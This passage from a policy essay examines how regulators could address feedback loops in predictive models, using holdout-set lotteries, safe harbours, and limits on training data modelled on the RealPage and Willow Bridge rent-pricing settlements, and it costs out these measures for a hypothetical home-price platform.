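The platform could reasonably object that outside estimates are too unreliable to justify penalties. The two studies that used Zillow's updates differed by a factor of about seven on how much Zillow's estimates influence asking prices. A regulator could use outside estimates to decide which firms to examine, and base penalties on the firms' own logs.

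### Protect careful experiments from lawsuits

A regulator can hardly require randomisation if other laws make it risky for firms. It is unknown how often such laws deter them. Malik and Manzoor mention scrutiny of the housing market as an obstacle but don't name a law.

Equal-treatment law is probably a small obstacle to a fair lottery, which doesn't select people by race or sex. But some of these laws also restrict neutral practices that hurt a protected group more than others, and hidden estimates would probably harm people in poor neighbourhoods the most. US lenders must also give refused credit applicants specific reasons, and an applicant might reasonably ask why someone with the same score got a loan. The lender would have to say that it refused the applicant because of the score and approved the other person by lottery.

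Consumer law could be a larger obstacle. US mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay, so they could hardly approve mortgages at random for people they expect to default. Small unsecured loans would be easier to randomise. A platform that deliberately adds errors to its estimates is at greater risk of breaking laws against misleading consumers than one that leaves some estimates blank and explains why.

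In medicine, the rules for a holdout set depend on whether it counts as research or as routine quality control. US rules for federally funded research normally require consent, but an ethics board can waive it if the study poses minimal risk and meets certain other conditions. Withholding a score that doctors consult once a year might qualify, but withholding a sepsis alert would not.

Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for firms that meet set conditions. For a holdout set, these might be:

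- The firm registers the design before it starts.
- The regulator or an independent body controls the lottery.
- The design limits the possible harm to each person, and ends early if the harm exceeds a set level.
- The firm compensates people who lose money.
- The firm publishes the results, whether or not they are flattering.

A regulator could compare the registered design with the firm's logs and check that the hidden homes resemble the rest in price and location. A firm that departed from its design would lose the protection.

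Companies could use the safe harbour to run profitable experiments on people who can't sue. It should therefore cover only experiments that measure a model's influence or accuracy, and should leave people's right to compensation intact. It also shouldn't protect a platform that measures an error of 8.0% but keeps advertising 6.8%.

### Restrict what a model may learn from

Courts and regulators can also control training data directly. The clearest example is the US government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. Dixon reported in May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the settlement (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

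The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set out these terms on training:

- RealPage may train its models on other owners' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its three existing models may not identify geographic effects more local than a state.
- RealPage must retrain its models within 180 days to comply.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that most leases last 12 months and only about 7% last longer. The settlement treats data at least 16 months old as containing no active leases. A monitor will oversee the company for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months.

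These terms are meant to prevent coordination among landlords, not feedback loops. The government says firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' confidential data. A year-old rent may still be one that RealPage's software recommended, and the age limit doesn't apply to a landlord's own data or to publicly advertised rents. If the software's recommendations influence those rents, the loop can continue.

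A minimum age for records delays a feedback loop without correcting it. In the first section's hospital example, if analysts had to wait a year before using any record, the score would take longer to reach 30% but would still settle there.

A rule aimed at feedback loops would have to restrict data by exposure instead of age. The simplest version would ban training on exposed cases. This could work for a pre-eclampsia score, which needs only about 10,000 women in its holdout set, but it would make the imagined platform's estimates much coarser. If the platform needs 25 sales to price a group of similar homes, it can price 16,000 groups separately using all 400,000 annual sales, but only 40 using the 1,000 sales with hidden estimates.

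A narrower rule would let firms train on exposed cases if they labelled them and tested each new version on unexposed cases before release. The platform could then keep its detailed estimates. The test would catch a large overall error in them, but not one confined to a few neighbourhoods.

#### How would a regulator check?

The checks can be quite detailed, as in a later settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 US apartments and has its own pricing software. The terms the government proposed in July 2026 would bar Willow Bridge from training that software on any outside confidential data, however old, but would still let it license software that complies with the RealPage terms (Department of Justice, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026).

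The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) adds that the government could inspect the code, a plain-language description of it, and documents on how the company trains the software. The company would also have to carry out annual audits. If it bought software from a supplier other than RealPage, that supplier would have to certify that the product complied. A regulator could use the same methods to check whether a firm had labelled its exposed cases and tested each version properly.

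The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* suggests that landlords can carry on "mostly with business as usual" under the federal RealPage settlement. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported that the government defended the deal against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement. A separate settlement of renters' claims, which a court approved in October, went further (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still suing, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ends their case.

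### One platform under all five measures

Together, the measures would require the imagined platform to do the following:

| | What the platform would do |
|---|---|
| Publish | Its median error on sales with visible estimates (6.8%) and hidden ones (8.0%), an archive of past estimates, and the dates of algorithm updates |
| Withhold | Estimates for 25,000 homes chosen by lottery, for at least a year |
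| Log | Each estimate, the version that produced it, when it was visible, the eventual sale price, and which sales each version learned from |
| Test | Each new version, on sales with hidden estimates |
| Show the regulator | The logs, the registered design of the experiment and, on request, the code |

Owners of the homes with hidden estimates would lose useful information, and about 1,000 of them would sell without it each year. If the platform paid each of these sellers $1,000, it would spend $1 million a year, or $2.50 for each of the 400,000 sales. It could pay them after the sale so the money didn't affect the price. The platform would also have to set up the logs and the lottery, which is much cheaper to do while building a system than afterward.

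The same payments would cost a platform with 10,000 sales a year $100 per sale. A threshold would spare small firms, but it could discourage a growing firm from crossing it. Regulators could reduce this problem by phasing in the requirement and letting small firms use the sales from the shared lottery. Even a small firm could keep proper logs and disclose that it had no unexposed cases.

Token compliance is harder to prevent. The platform could publish the 8.0% on an obscure page and still base the price ranges beside its estimates on the 6.8%. The rule should therefore also apply to those ranges, which would make them about 18% wider.

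An overall average could also hide the worst errors. For the cheapest homes, where reliance is about 50%, the stated error would be half its true size. The regulator could require separate figures for cheap and expensive homes. This needn't make the holdout set much larger, because about 200 sales of cheap homes with hidden estimates would be enough to detect a gap that large.

A regulator unsure whether the full scheme is worthwhile could begin with the logs, the archive and the disclosure about unexposed cases, none of which requires anyone to go without a prediction. Outsiders could use the archive to estimate how strongly each platform influences prices. The regulator could then require holdout sets only where that influence proved substantial.
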